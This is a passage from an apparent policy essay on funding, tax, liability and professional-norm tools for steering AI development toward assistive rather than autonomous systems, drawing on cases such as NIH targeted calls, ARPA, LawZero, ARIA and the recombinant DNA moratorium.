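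Prizes were common in the 1700s, but grants gradually replaced them. A newspaper article that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Prizes versus Grants* gives a good reason for the change, that scientists came to need expensive equipment and staff before they could discover anything, and a less worthy one, that grants made life easier for officials and scientists. The good reason applies strongly to AI, because a team has to pay for computing long before it has a result. A prize for the best diagnostic assistant would therefore favour groups that already had money, and a frontier company might win it by adapting an agent it had built for other purposes.

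Free compute removes part of that obstacle. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for Scientist AI, Bengio's design for a capable system without goals. But a team cannot pay salaries with donated computing time, and the donor can stop providing it. NVIDIA also sells chips to the companies that build agents, so its donation is weak evidence that it prefers one kind of AI over another.

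With an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies supplied the vaccines, but they had nearly finished developing them when the promise was made, so the case is better evidence about expanding production than about redirecting research. A health service could similarly promise to buy 5,000 licences for a diagnostic assistant that leaves every diagnosis to a doctor.

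Procurement is simpler because the public body buys a product already on sale or orders a version of it. For instance, the contract can require staff to approve each decision about a benefit claim. The buyer then has to check that staff keep the approval step switched on and read what they approve.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Grants redirect research only if scientists are willing to change what they study. The best estimates of how much money it takes to persuade them come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, examined the NIH's targeted calls for proposals, which typically set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children.

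For each call, Myers knew how much money was on offer, how close each scientist's earlier publications were to the topic and who applied. Each scientist's decision whether to apply showed whether they thought a chance at the money was worth the change of direction, which was larger for more distant topics. From many such decisions, Myers could infer how much money makes up for a given change of direction.

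In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a summary for a general audience, Myers (2019) estimates that it would cost roughly $4 million to change a scientist's work by 30 per cent, more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants. An appendix by Myers to *The Elasticity of Science* shows that even a small change can be expensive. A scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys might next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, which is very similar work, or a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, which is about as different as a typical next project. To make the second choice as attractive as the first, the NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding.

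The closeness of a call's topic to a scientist's past work affected whether they applied far more than the size of the award did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the closest 1 per cent to the topic had roughly 100 times as much effect as being at the 80th percentile. Even so, Myers found that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, enough to more than offset the extra cost.

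Myers also tested whether winners do the research the funder wanted. He compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Some supporters of assistive AI may be satisfied with a temporary change. In a discussion of the Foresight Institute's tool AI scenario, one of the institute's writers said that the people they consulted mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution. But funders would have to keep paying if the interim period lasted longer than their original grants.

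AI researchers may be cheaper to redirect than biologists, who often need pieces of laboratory equipment that cost more than $100,000 each. An engineer who builds agents for programmers could immediately start building assistants for them with the same models and most of the same code, but could switch back just as easily when the grant ran out. A researcher earning a frontier company's salary would also probably want far more money than a biologist to change direction.

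### Calls that work without paying

A study of Swedish grants reached a different conclusion about how targeted calls work. Mancuso and Broström examined 21 calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. They used software to measure how similar each scientist's publications were to the call's text, both before and after the call. They then compared the winners with rejected applicants and with comparable scientists who had not applied.

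Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants did, as the researchers expected, but winners moved no faster than rejected applicants. Writing a proposal may give people new ideas and collaborators, which they keep whether or not they win. If so, a funder also changes what some unfunded applicants work on. A less encouraging possibility is that the applicants were already heading towards the topic and applied for that reason.

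The two studies found different effects of winning, but they also differ in country, field and method. Myers's comparison is more convincing on that point because chance differences in budgets separated his winners from his losers. The Swedish result is still a reason not to judge a programme by its winners alone. After a call for proposals, a funder might see 20 funded teams move into assistive AI and credit its grants, even though the teams it rejected had moved just as far.

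Prizes seem to attract people to a topic by raising its standing. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) analysed nearly all recognised scientific prizes and more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. In the five to ten years after a prize, a prizewinning topic produced 40 per cent more papers and attracted 37 per cent more newcomers than a similar topic without one. Extra funding did not explain the growth.

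Most of these prizes honour past work, so the figures do not apply directly to a cash reward for the first team to reach a goal. Prize committees may also pick topics that are already about to grow. Even so, a respected annual award for assistive AI would cost very little by the field's standards. Prizes so far have been modest. The Foresight Institute offered $5,000, to be shared among eight people, for comments on forecasting questions about its two scenarios.

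A legislature's request may also change before it reaches a laboratory. After the Zika outbreak of 2016 and 2017, Congress asked the NIH for research on the virus. The resulting call, described in the appendix by Myers, included a Zika vaccine but also covered many other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria. Officials could just as easily turn a request for assistive AI into a call for "trustworthy AI", which builders of autonomous agents could also apply for.

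### Stem cells after the 2001 limits

A funder can also try to discourage research by refusing to pay for it. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only with cell lines that already existed. Many of those lines had little medical value because mouse cells had contaminated them. Scientists could still use private or state money to create and study new ones.

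Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to measure the policy's effect. They counted the later papers that cited 16 early articles on human embryonic stem cells, separating papers by US authors from the rest. Because the US share might have fallen anyway as other countries spent more on science, they made the same count for 51 early articles on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also took off in 1998 with an American breakthrough, but no comparable policy affected it. If the US share fell further in stem cell research than in RNA interference, the difference was probably due to the policy or the uncertainty around it.

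US output was about 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001 and 59 per cent below it in 2002 and 2003. From 2004 to 2007 the shortfall averaged 29 per cent, and by 2007 it was too small to distinguish from zero. Furman and colleagues found two main routes to recovery:

- **Private money at elite universities.** Output at the top 25 US universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, for example, opened in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Other US institutions recovered only in part.
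- **Partners abroad.** Papers that US scientists wrote with foreign colleagues declined in 2001 but not afterwards, whereas papers with only US authors fell much further.

State governments also offered money, but little of it had arrived by the time the recovery began. To keep working, scientists who used both federal and private money had to run physically separate laboratories, so that they used no federal equipment for the restricted work.

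The method misses research that did not build on the 16 early articles, and it cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the uncertainty that followed the 2000 election. But it gives a fair idea of what would happen if the US government stopped funding autonomous AI at universities. Teams that depend on federal grants would do less of it for a few years, and the richest universities would find other funding.

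Furman and colleagues expect scientists to get around a funding rule most often when the subject is exciting, other money is available and scientists reject the reason for the rule. Autonomous AI clearly meets the first two conditions but only partly meets the third, since many AI researchers share the worries behind the proposal. Such a rule would barely affect the frontier companies, because they do not depend on research grants.

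### ARPA and interactive computing

Public money once did much to make computers more assistive. In 1962, two years after he proposed his partnership between people and computers, Licklider joined ARPA to run its new computing research office. Computers were so expensive that most people handed in their programs and waited hours for the results. Licklider's office paid for time-sharing, in which a computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. In 1963 the office began funding Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which became a centre of this work.

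ARPA also supported Engelbart's laboratory in California. In December 1968 he showed engineers a system with a mouse, linked documents and a way for two people in different places to edit the same text. Little of this had an obvious commercial buyer at the time.

ARPA had advantages that a funder of assistive AI now lacks. It was one of the main sources of money for ambitious computing research, so researchers had few better offers. Many of those it supported were students, who had no established topic to give up. It also did not have to persuade anyone to abandon autonomous machines, because the same office also funded some of the leading AI laboratories.

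In 1969 Congress adopted the Mansfield Amendment, which required the Defense Department's research to have a direct military purpose. In response, ARPA moved towards shorter projects with clearer military uses, and in the 1970s it cut its support for basic AI research and for Engelbart's laboratory. Several of the people it had funded went to a new Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, where they built the Alto in 1973, an early personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen.

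As with stem cells, researchers moved to where the funding was and kept working on what interested them. In the 1970s, private funders happened to favour personal computers, which extend what a person can do. Most private funding in AI now goes to agents, so researchers who lose a public grant for assistive AI are likely to end up building agents.

### LawZero's growth

Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is the clearest current attempt to fund an alternative to AI agents. It started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). By August it had more than $35 million, including a Gates Foundation grant for new benchmarks and algorithms, as Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*.

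In February 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced that the government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, reports that the organisation planned to grow to more than 200 staff. In September Canada and Germany promised it "up to" C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), so the final amount may be smaller. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, writes that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

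LawZero announced its main published result, the safety theorem, in July, before the two governments made their promise. A budget of tens of millions was evidently enough to develop the theory. Training a system large enough to test it will cost much more, which explains the emphasis on computing.

Solomon described the investment as a way to strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity", meaning its ability to build AI without depending on foreign companies. Scientist AI fits that aim for now, but an impressive Canadian agent would fit it equally well. Bengio already plans to build agents on top of his predictor, and a government that wants visible results may encourage him to do so sooner.

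### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published the first plan for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024. The programme aimed to surround powerful AI with a "gatekeeper" that would let the AI act only when there was mathematical evidence that the action was safe enough. ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade countries to require such gatekeepers. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine British teams were to develop methods for giving AI systems numerical safety guarantees.

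The largest award was to be £18 million for a non-profit organisation that would train AI to use these methods. Up to five teams received money to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. ARIA then cancelled the award.

The programme's director at the time, David Dalrymple, gave the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to produce. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably not choose any of the applicants. ARIA moved the money to open-source tools for writing and checking mathematical proofs about software and other systems.

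By May 2026 the aims had changed as well. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now tries to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. Its tools are meant for "fleets of AI agents" that produce software and proofs that it is correct. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds a cybersecurity product to test the approach.

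Part of the new plan is assistive, since it funds ways for a small team of people to direct and check the work of many agents. But ARIA also hopes to use AI safely in fields that now require a person to oversee each step. If the proofs are good enough, fewer people will be needed. Someone who mainly wants AI to remain controllable could count that as a success, but it would do little for someone who wants people to keep making the decisions.

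Another ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, openly supports autonomy. Almeida (2026), in *UK's ARIA Opens £50M Fund for Trustworthy AI Agent Research*, reports that it will spend nearly £50 million on helping autonomous agents deal with one another safely. That is almost as much as ARIA is spending on its whole Safeguarded AI programme.

### The size of the programmes

LawZero's first $35 million, the C$300 million and ARIA's £59 million total about US$330 million, at 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar and $1.33 to the pound. That money has to last several years. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, based on press reports of its audited accounts. The combined budgets of LawZero and Safeguarded AI would have covered about three and a half days of those costs.

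Spending has since grown. Sacra, which sells financial data, puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These comparisons exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the companies spend much of their money on serving customers. But even if research had made up only a tenth of OpenAI's costs, the company would still have spent ten times the combined budgets on it in a single year.

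Salaries would use up the public money quickly. If LawZero paid 200 staff the $400,000 a year that Anthropic has advertised for entry-level jobs, it would spend $80 million a year before buying any computing. Myers estimates that it costs $4 million to shift one scientist's research by 30 per cent, so $330 million would partly shift the work of only about 80 scientists.

Supporters can answer that a funder need not outspend the companies. A method that works can spread at little cost, as time-sharing did, and a few million dollars can determine what a university laboratory studies. LawZero produced its theorem on a budget that a frontier company would spend in hours. This answer is persuasive for theory, evaluation methods and specialised tools.

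The argument is less persuasive for anything that requires a model as capable as the best agents, as a guardrail based on Scientist AI would. ARIA's experience also counts against it. The agency cancelled its largest planned award because companies were likely to produce much of the same capability anyway, and sooner than a public programme could.

Purchasing budgets are much larger than research budgets. Governments in rich countries typically spend more than a tenth of national income on goods and services, from hospital equipment to office software. If even a small part of that went to assistive AI, it could exceed every grant described here. This spending also recurs every year, so a company could plan around it, which it cannot do with a prize.

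### Assistive research that improves agents

Research meant for assistants can also make agents better. Economists call such side effects spillovers, and they can be large enough to defeat the purpose of a grant. Suppose that a piece of research raises the expected profit from an assistant by *t* and the expected profit from an agent by *a*. Then

change in the payoff gap = *a* − *t*

The research helps to steer a company towards the assistant only if it adds more to the value of the assistant (*t*) than to the value of the agent (*a*). For example, a company might expect $50 million from an agent for insurance claims and $30 million from an assistant, a gap of $20 million. A public grant intended to support assistants then pays for better software to read handwritten forms. This adds $4 million to the value of the assistant, whose users can already read the forms themselves, and $9 million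 to the value of the agent, which works without a person to read them. The gap grows to $25 million.

Tools from ARIA, a public agency, may help companies train models that need less human checking, which would work against steering research toward assistive AI. Dalrymple said that frontier companies want difficult new tasks for training their models and would be free to use the tools for this. A program that checks proofs is useful for training because a model can't succeed with a solution that merely passes a few tests. Dalrymple regards this use as an advantage, since better models would make the tools more useful.

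The usual reply is that funders can choose fields with little spillover. Research on how to show the insurance company's staff which claims deserve a second look might have raised the assistant's value by $6 million and the agent's by $1 million, which would have shrunk the gap to $15 million. Studies of how people learn to work with AI should have a similar effect, and so should tests that score a person and an AI together. A modest grant could pay for the volunteers those tests need.

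In the *CentaurBench* experiments, the model that did a task best was often not the one that gave the best advice about it. This is some evidence that research on giving advice might improve assistants without improving agents nearly as much. But the advice in those experiments went to another AI model. Companies now run agents in teams, so a model that learns to explain a task clearly to a person may also become better at managing other agents.

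A funder could reduce this risk by paying for work tied to a particular group of users, such as software that fits ward nurses' routines. It could also leave subjects such as planning and general reasoning to others. But it would have to forecast spillovers years ahead, and many of the people best able to do that are employed by the companies that would benefit.

Buying finished assistants avoids much of the problem, because the public body pays for copies of a product and does not have to publish a new method. But if a hospital buys its assistant from a frontier company, the profit may help train the company's next agent. The hospital could avoid this by buying from a supplier that makes only assistants, if it can find one.

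## Taxes and liability that make autonomy costlier

Grants and purchases make assistive AI more rewarding. A government can also shrink the payoff gap by using taxes and liability law to make autonomous AI less profitable. Both measures leave companies free to build what they like.

### Why research follows profit

The theory of directed technical change holds that research flows toward the technologies that prices, markets and policy make most profitable. An improvement earns more if more people buy the product it improves, so a policy that moves customers from one product to another also moves research. Past research also tends to keep a field on whichever technology got ahead first, which economists call path dependence. A company that has spent decades on petrol engines has the engineers, test equipment and patents to improve them cheaply, but none of these for batteries.

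Because of path dependence, a temporary tax can also change a field permanently if it is high enough. Suppose a year's research earns $1 million for every unit of existing knowledge, and companies have 100 units about agents and 40 about assistants. A 50 per cent tax on the earnings from agents leaves $50 million, which is still more than the $40 million from assistants, so companies keep working on agents and add to their knowledge of them. A 65 per cent tax leaves $35 million, so they switch to assistants. If they then add 10 units of knowledge about assistants each year, assistants are ahead after seven years, and the government can drop the tax without companies switching back.

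### Fuel prices and car patents

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) tested the theory on the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. To see how a carbon tax would affect research, they used the price of fuel, including tax, as a stand-in for the carbon tax. Their data covered 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. They counted patents on electric, hybrid or hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on the internal combustion engine as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they included only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States.

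Because fuel taxes differ between countries and each company depends more on some countries than on others, Aghion and colleagues gave each company its own fuel price. This was an average that put more weight on the countries where the company had taken out more patents before 1986. When Germany raised its fuel tax, for example, a company with mostly German patents faced a larger increase than one with mostly American patents. Comparing one year with another instead would have been misleading, because many other things changed along with fuel prices.

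The table shows how many more or fewer patents a company typically produced after a 10 per cent rise in each factor.

| 10 per cent rise in | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | +9.7% | −5.7% |
| The company's own past clean patents | +3.1% | No change |
| The company's own past dirty patents | +1.4% | +5.6% |
| Other companies' clean patents in the same countries | +2.7% | −0.9% |
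| Other companies' dirty patents in the same countries | −1.7% | +1.5% |

The evidence supported both parts of the theory. Companies shifted their research toward clean technology when fuel became more expensive, and they tended to continue the kind of research they and their neighbours had done before. However, public research subsidies for clean transport had no detectable effect in the main results, which gives some reason to doubt that grants alone could redirect AI.

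In 2005 inventors filed about 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones. By these estimates, a 40 per cent rise in fuel prices would have brought both clean and dirty patents to about 83. Clean technology takes longer to catch up in accumulated knowledge. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, clean knowledge overtook dirty knowledge in 2020 if fuel prices rose permanently by 40 per cent, but only after 2030 if they rose by 10 per cent. The 40 per cent rise had much less effect when the researchers removed path dependence from the model. They see this as a case for strong early action that governments could later relax.

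As with clean and dirty cars, the same companies often make both assistants and agents, customers can sometimes use one in place of the other, and agents, like dirty cars, have a large head start. But a fuel tax can easily target dirty cars, because burning fuel is what makes them dirty. Agents and assistants run on the same chips and electricity, so a tax on computing would fall on both, like a tax on petrol and batteries together. It might add more to the cost of agents, since they usually run for longer, but an assistant that needs an hour of computing for one hard question would also be taxed. A tax on autonomy itself would need an agreed measure of autonomy, and the same product can get very different ratings on the published scales.

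Companies would also look for cheap ways to reduce the tax they owe. Aghion and colleagues found that "grey" patents, which make ordinary engines more efficient, seemed to rise slightly with fuel prices. The equivalent in AI might be an agent that occasionally pauses for a person to click "approve".

Spillovers are also larger in AI than in the car industry, where a better piston is no use to an electric vehicle. If most new knowledge about AI improves both assistants and agents, companies cannot build a lead in assistants that would outlast the tax. Even the 40 per cent rise would have cut dirty patents by only about 17 per cent. A cut of that size helps the climate, because every tonne of carbon dioxide avoided reduces the harm, but it would not reassure someone who fears that even one group will build a superintelligence.

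### How the US taxes workers and software

US taxes may already encourage automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate an effective tax rate on labour of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The rate on software and equipment was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the tax reform of 2017. About half of the fall came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of their purchases sooner. In 2025 Congress restored the most generous version of those rules, so the gap between the two rates has probably not narrowed.

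If a bookkeeper would do a job for $42,000 after tax, and the tax on labour is 30 per cent, the employer has to pay $60,000. Software that costs $55,000 would then replace the bookkeeper. Without the tax, the employer would have kept the bookkeeper and paid $13,000 less than the software costs.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital, and that adopting them would raise employment by about 4 per cent. If that is politically impossible, they suggest an automation tax of about 10 per cent on machines that do tasks at which people have a relative advantage. Employers would then automate such a task only if it cut their costs by more than 10 per cent. They reason that automating a borderline task saves almost nothing but still puts someone out of work.

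The Tax Foundation, a US research group, objects to this view of automation, arguing that self-checkout machines, for example, may not make cashiers more productive at the till but do free them for other useful work. The think tank ITIF (2020) disputes the comparison of tax rates in a related MIT report and argues that heavier taxes on machinery would hold back wages.

A lower tax on labour would favour assistants over autonomous agents, because an assistant is useful only to an employer who also pays a person. A higher tax on all software would be less targeted, because it would make assistants more expensive along with agents.

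### Pro-worker AI

Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists behind the tax estimates, has since made a broader proposal with David Autor and Simon Johnson in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026). They define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They think only technologies that create new tasks for people are certain to meet this standard.

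They describe three imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides the wearer of a camera-equipped hard hat through every step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the repair. Another analyzes a trained mechanic's photographs and notes, recommends tests and sets practice problems. Both need a person, but only the tool for trained mechanics makes their training worth more. The hard-hat tool is hardly assistive, since the person only carries out the software's instructions.

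Acemoglu and colleagues offer several reasons why companies underinvest in the second kind of tool. Like Brynjolfsson, they argue that automation lets owners keep more of the gains. They add that a company may therefore automate skilled jobs even if this lowers productivity. Path dependence is another reason, because AI companies already have the staff and customers for automation software.

The paper suggests nine policies, including equal tax treatment for hiring workers and buying software, tougher competition law and a stronger voice for workers. It also proposes giving people more legal control over the expertise that companies use to train AI. If employers had to pay staff before recording their work to build AI that replaces them, that AI would cost more.

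The paper favors starting with health care and education, because governments already pay for so much of them. Public insurance covers 43 per cent of US health spending. After a 2009 law combined payments with penalties, the share of US hospitals with electronic records rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. This is good evidence that money can change what hospitals buy, but electronic records already existed, so the law did not have to redirect research.

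The economist Joshua Gans complains that even after reading the paper he doesn't know what pro-worker AI is. The label is hard to apply in practice, because a tool that helps nurses do some of a doctor's work is good for nurses and perhaps bad for doctors. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) adds that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that nobody in Washington can plan. Both objections are weaker against the tax proposal, which requires officials to equalise two rates rather than judge individual products.

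### Job loss and superintelligence

The economists designed these policies to protect jobs and wages. In their 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues say they cannot rule out AGI but consider it distant, so they had little reason to design a policy to prevent it.

An automation tax would probably do little to discourage superintelligence, because it deters the least useful automation. A 10 per cent tax stops an employer from buying software that would cut costs by 5 per cent, but not software that would cut them by 90 per cent. It could make highly capable systems more attractive relative to mediocre ones. A company that values its chance of capturing the market for human labour at $3 billion would still value it at about $2.7 billion after the tax. The tax also applies when a machine takes over a worker's task, so a company could train a superintelligence and use it for its own research before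 owing much.

Taxes might still have an indirect effect. Investors finance frontier models partly because they expect to profit from automation, so a heavy enough tax on automation would leave less money for training those models. But the tax would have to be far heavier than any these economists recommend.

A 2021 draft of Korinek and Stiglitz's *Steering Technological Progress* gives intelligent assistants as an example of the innovation that governments should favour. The 2026 version identifies a deeper problem with relying on jobs to justify this. In its model, the benefits of steering technology toward workers are greatest where the social safety net works badly. These benefits rise at first as technology reduces the value of labour, but past a certain point they fall, and governments do better to redistribute income. Steering then focuses more on human well-being than on productivity.

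The economic case for assistive AI may therefore weaken just as AI becomes capable enough that people worry about losing control of it. People who care about jobs and people who care about superintelligence could agree on policy today but disagree later.

### Strict liability with safe harbours

Liability is tied more closely to danger than a tax is, because what a company pays depends on the harm it does. An injured person ordinarily has to prove negligence, meaning that someone was careless. Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for the harm pays even if they took every reasonable precaution.

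The liability rule affects what companies build as well as how carefully they build it. Suppose a careful company's agent would still cause $20 million of harm a year, and would earn $15 million a year more than an assistant. Under a negligence rule, the company owes nothing and sells the agent. Under strict liability, it would make $5 million a year less from the agent than from the assistant, so it sells the assistant.

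Aguirre would impose strict liability on AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable. US law already applies it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as transporting explosives, and to keeping wild animals. The liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the responsible companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves. This matters because one company may train a model, another host it and a third build the product.

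An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* lists several safe harbours, which are conditions that return a developer to the ordinary negligence rule. The developer would have to show that its system

- uses no more than a tenth of the computing power at which Aguirre would ban systems outright,
- is weak, performing below expert level at its intended tasks,
- is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks,
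- is passive, with very little ability to act or finish complex tasks without direct human control, even after modest modification, or
- is safe, secure and controllable, with a guarantee or a risk analysis to support the claim.

A credible estimate would be enough for the computing threshold. For the others, the developer would prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, which a government agency or an approved auditor would have to accept. A self-driving car, for instance, would qualify as narrow, though existing road-safety rules would still apply.

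The words "even after modest modification" cover the loop of ordinary code that turns a question-answering model into an agent. But they also exclude most of today's capable chatbots, since anyone with access to one can write such a loop. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a highly capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests limiting its ability to plan, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Until such designs work, the scheme would reward narrow AI more than general-purpose assistants. The leading models of 2026 would probably fall under strict liability immediately, which would give their makers a strong reason to oppose the scheme.

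### Harm that exceeds a company's wealth

A company cannot pay more than it owns. If *p* is the chance of a disaster, *H* is the harm and *W* is the company's wealth, then

expected payment = *p* × the smaller of *H* and *W*

A system with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm has an expected harm of $10 billion. If the company that builds it is worth $100 billion, it can lose at most that amount, so its expected payment is only $1 billion and other people bear the remaining $9 billion. A company that expected to earn $3 billion more from this system than from an assistant would therefore build it, but would not if it had to bear the full cost.

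The largest AI companies are worth well over $100 billion, so they have more to lose in a lawsuit than smaller developers do. That gives them a reason to move dangerous work into small companies or subsidiaries. Nobody could sue if AI killed everyone, and a volunteer project that releases an open-weight model may have no money to pay damages.

The company also decides using its own estimate of *p*. If it believes the chance is one in 1,000, it expects to pay $100 million. Liability therefore has the least effect on the company that most underestimates the danger, and because of the unilateralist's curse, that company may be the one that goes ahead.

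### Insurance, near misses and prison

Governments could require AI developers to buy insurance, as they do for drivers and nuclear power stations. If the company in the example had to buy $400 billion of cover, a fair premium for a 1 per cent risk would be $4 billion. Adding its own expected loss of $1 billion would bring its expected cost to $5 billion, more than the $3 billion it hoped to gain. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company and offer a discount for safer designs.

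Probably no one would sell this insurance, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to price it from. Hurricane Katrina, one of the most expensive disasters they have faced, cost them roughly $100 billion in today's money. American nuclear operators share about $16 billion in pooled cover, and the law limits their liability beyond that. An AI industry forced to buy insurance would probably ask for a similar limit, which would bring back the original problem.

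Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making companies pay extra for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. Suppose such near misses are 100 times as likely as the disaster in the example, so the company should expect one. A $9 billion penalty for a near miss would make up the whole shortfall, and the company could afford it.

The court would have to decide how close the accident came to a catastrophe, which experts may dispute. American courts also limit punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the near miss did $10 million of harm, a $9 billion penalty would be 900 times the compensation. Congress might avoid this limit by setting a civil penalty in law. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, which is a harder problem. Aviation regulators, by contrast, give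 some protection to pilots who report their own mistakes.

Aguirre also wants executives and board members to be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. He argues that lawsuits take years and usually end in fines too small to matter to these companies. Prison frightens people however rich they are. But prosecutors would have to prove serious wrongdoing, and an executive who sincerely believed the system was safe might not be guilty of it. The threat could also drive cautious people out of these jobs and leave the most confident people in charge.

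A court injunction avoids these difficulties because it can stop an activity before it causes harm. Aguirre proposes that the law specify when judges could halt the training or use of a dangerous system. A judge would then have to assess a danger on which AI researchers disagree, perhaps using evidence that only the company has. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks and that regulation must eventually do so. He values liability mainly because legislators could introduce it sooner.

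### Liability law at the end of 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity would make proving one excessively difficult. Free open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

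Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal files, but not for purely financial losses. If an AI agent wrongly refuses an insurance claim, for instance, the customer would have to rely on other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence by AI companies easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

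In the United States, liability for AI comes mainly from state law, and courts are still working out whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case will not produce a final ruling. Since January 2026 a California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

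These laws may give assistants a small advantage, although they do not charge more for autonomy itself. When a doctor signs a diagnosis, the doctor and the hospital take on much of the responsibility, whereas a company that sells a fully autonomous diagnostic system has nobody to share it with. But the advantage depends only on the signature, and a busy doctor can sign a diagnosis without reading it.

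## Professional norms and researchers' refusal to do certain work

Professional norms, or shared expectations among colleagues about what they will and won't do, can change behaviour without the legislature or court that taxes and lawsuits need. They work mainly by making groups lose more reputation when they build autonomous AI, which can offset part of the payoff gap. Biologists have tried several times to use norms to hold back a line of research, with very different results.

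### How colleagues enforce a norm

A scientist who breaks a norm may lose the respect of colleagues, and with it invitations, prizes and collaborators. This penalty works only if colleagues find out and the scientist cares what they think. A company founder who answers to investors may have much less to lose than a virologist who relies on other laboratories for samples.

Staff can refuse to do the work, which matters most when few people have their skills. If a project needs 20 specialists and 90 per cent of all such specialists refuse to join, it cannot fill its posts when only 100 exist, because just ten are willing, but it can go ahead when 10,000 exist, because 1,000 are.

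Recruits may also prefer a rival with a better reputation, forcing a company to pay more or accept weaker candidates. This can happen only if a better employer exists and recruits know how the two differ.

Journals can reject papers and funders can refuse grants, but these sanctions only affect researchers who want to publish or need the money. Frontier companies are funded by investment and sales and keep many of their best methods secret, so the sanctions affect them much less than they affect university laboratories.

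### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a class that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The teacher, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Mertz gave up the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended that line of work. A year later Mertz said that she had sterilised her hybrid DNA instead of putting it into bacteria.

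By 1973 a simpler method allowed biologists to join DNA from almost any two organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they lacked, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California ended the moratorium and drew up safety guidelines, which the NIH then made a condition of its grants.

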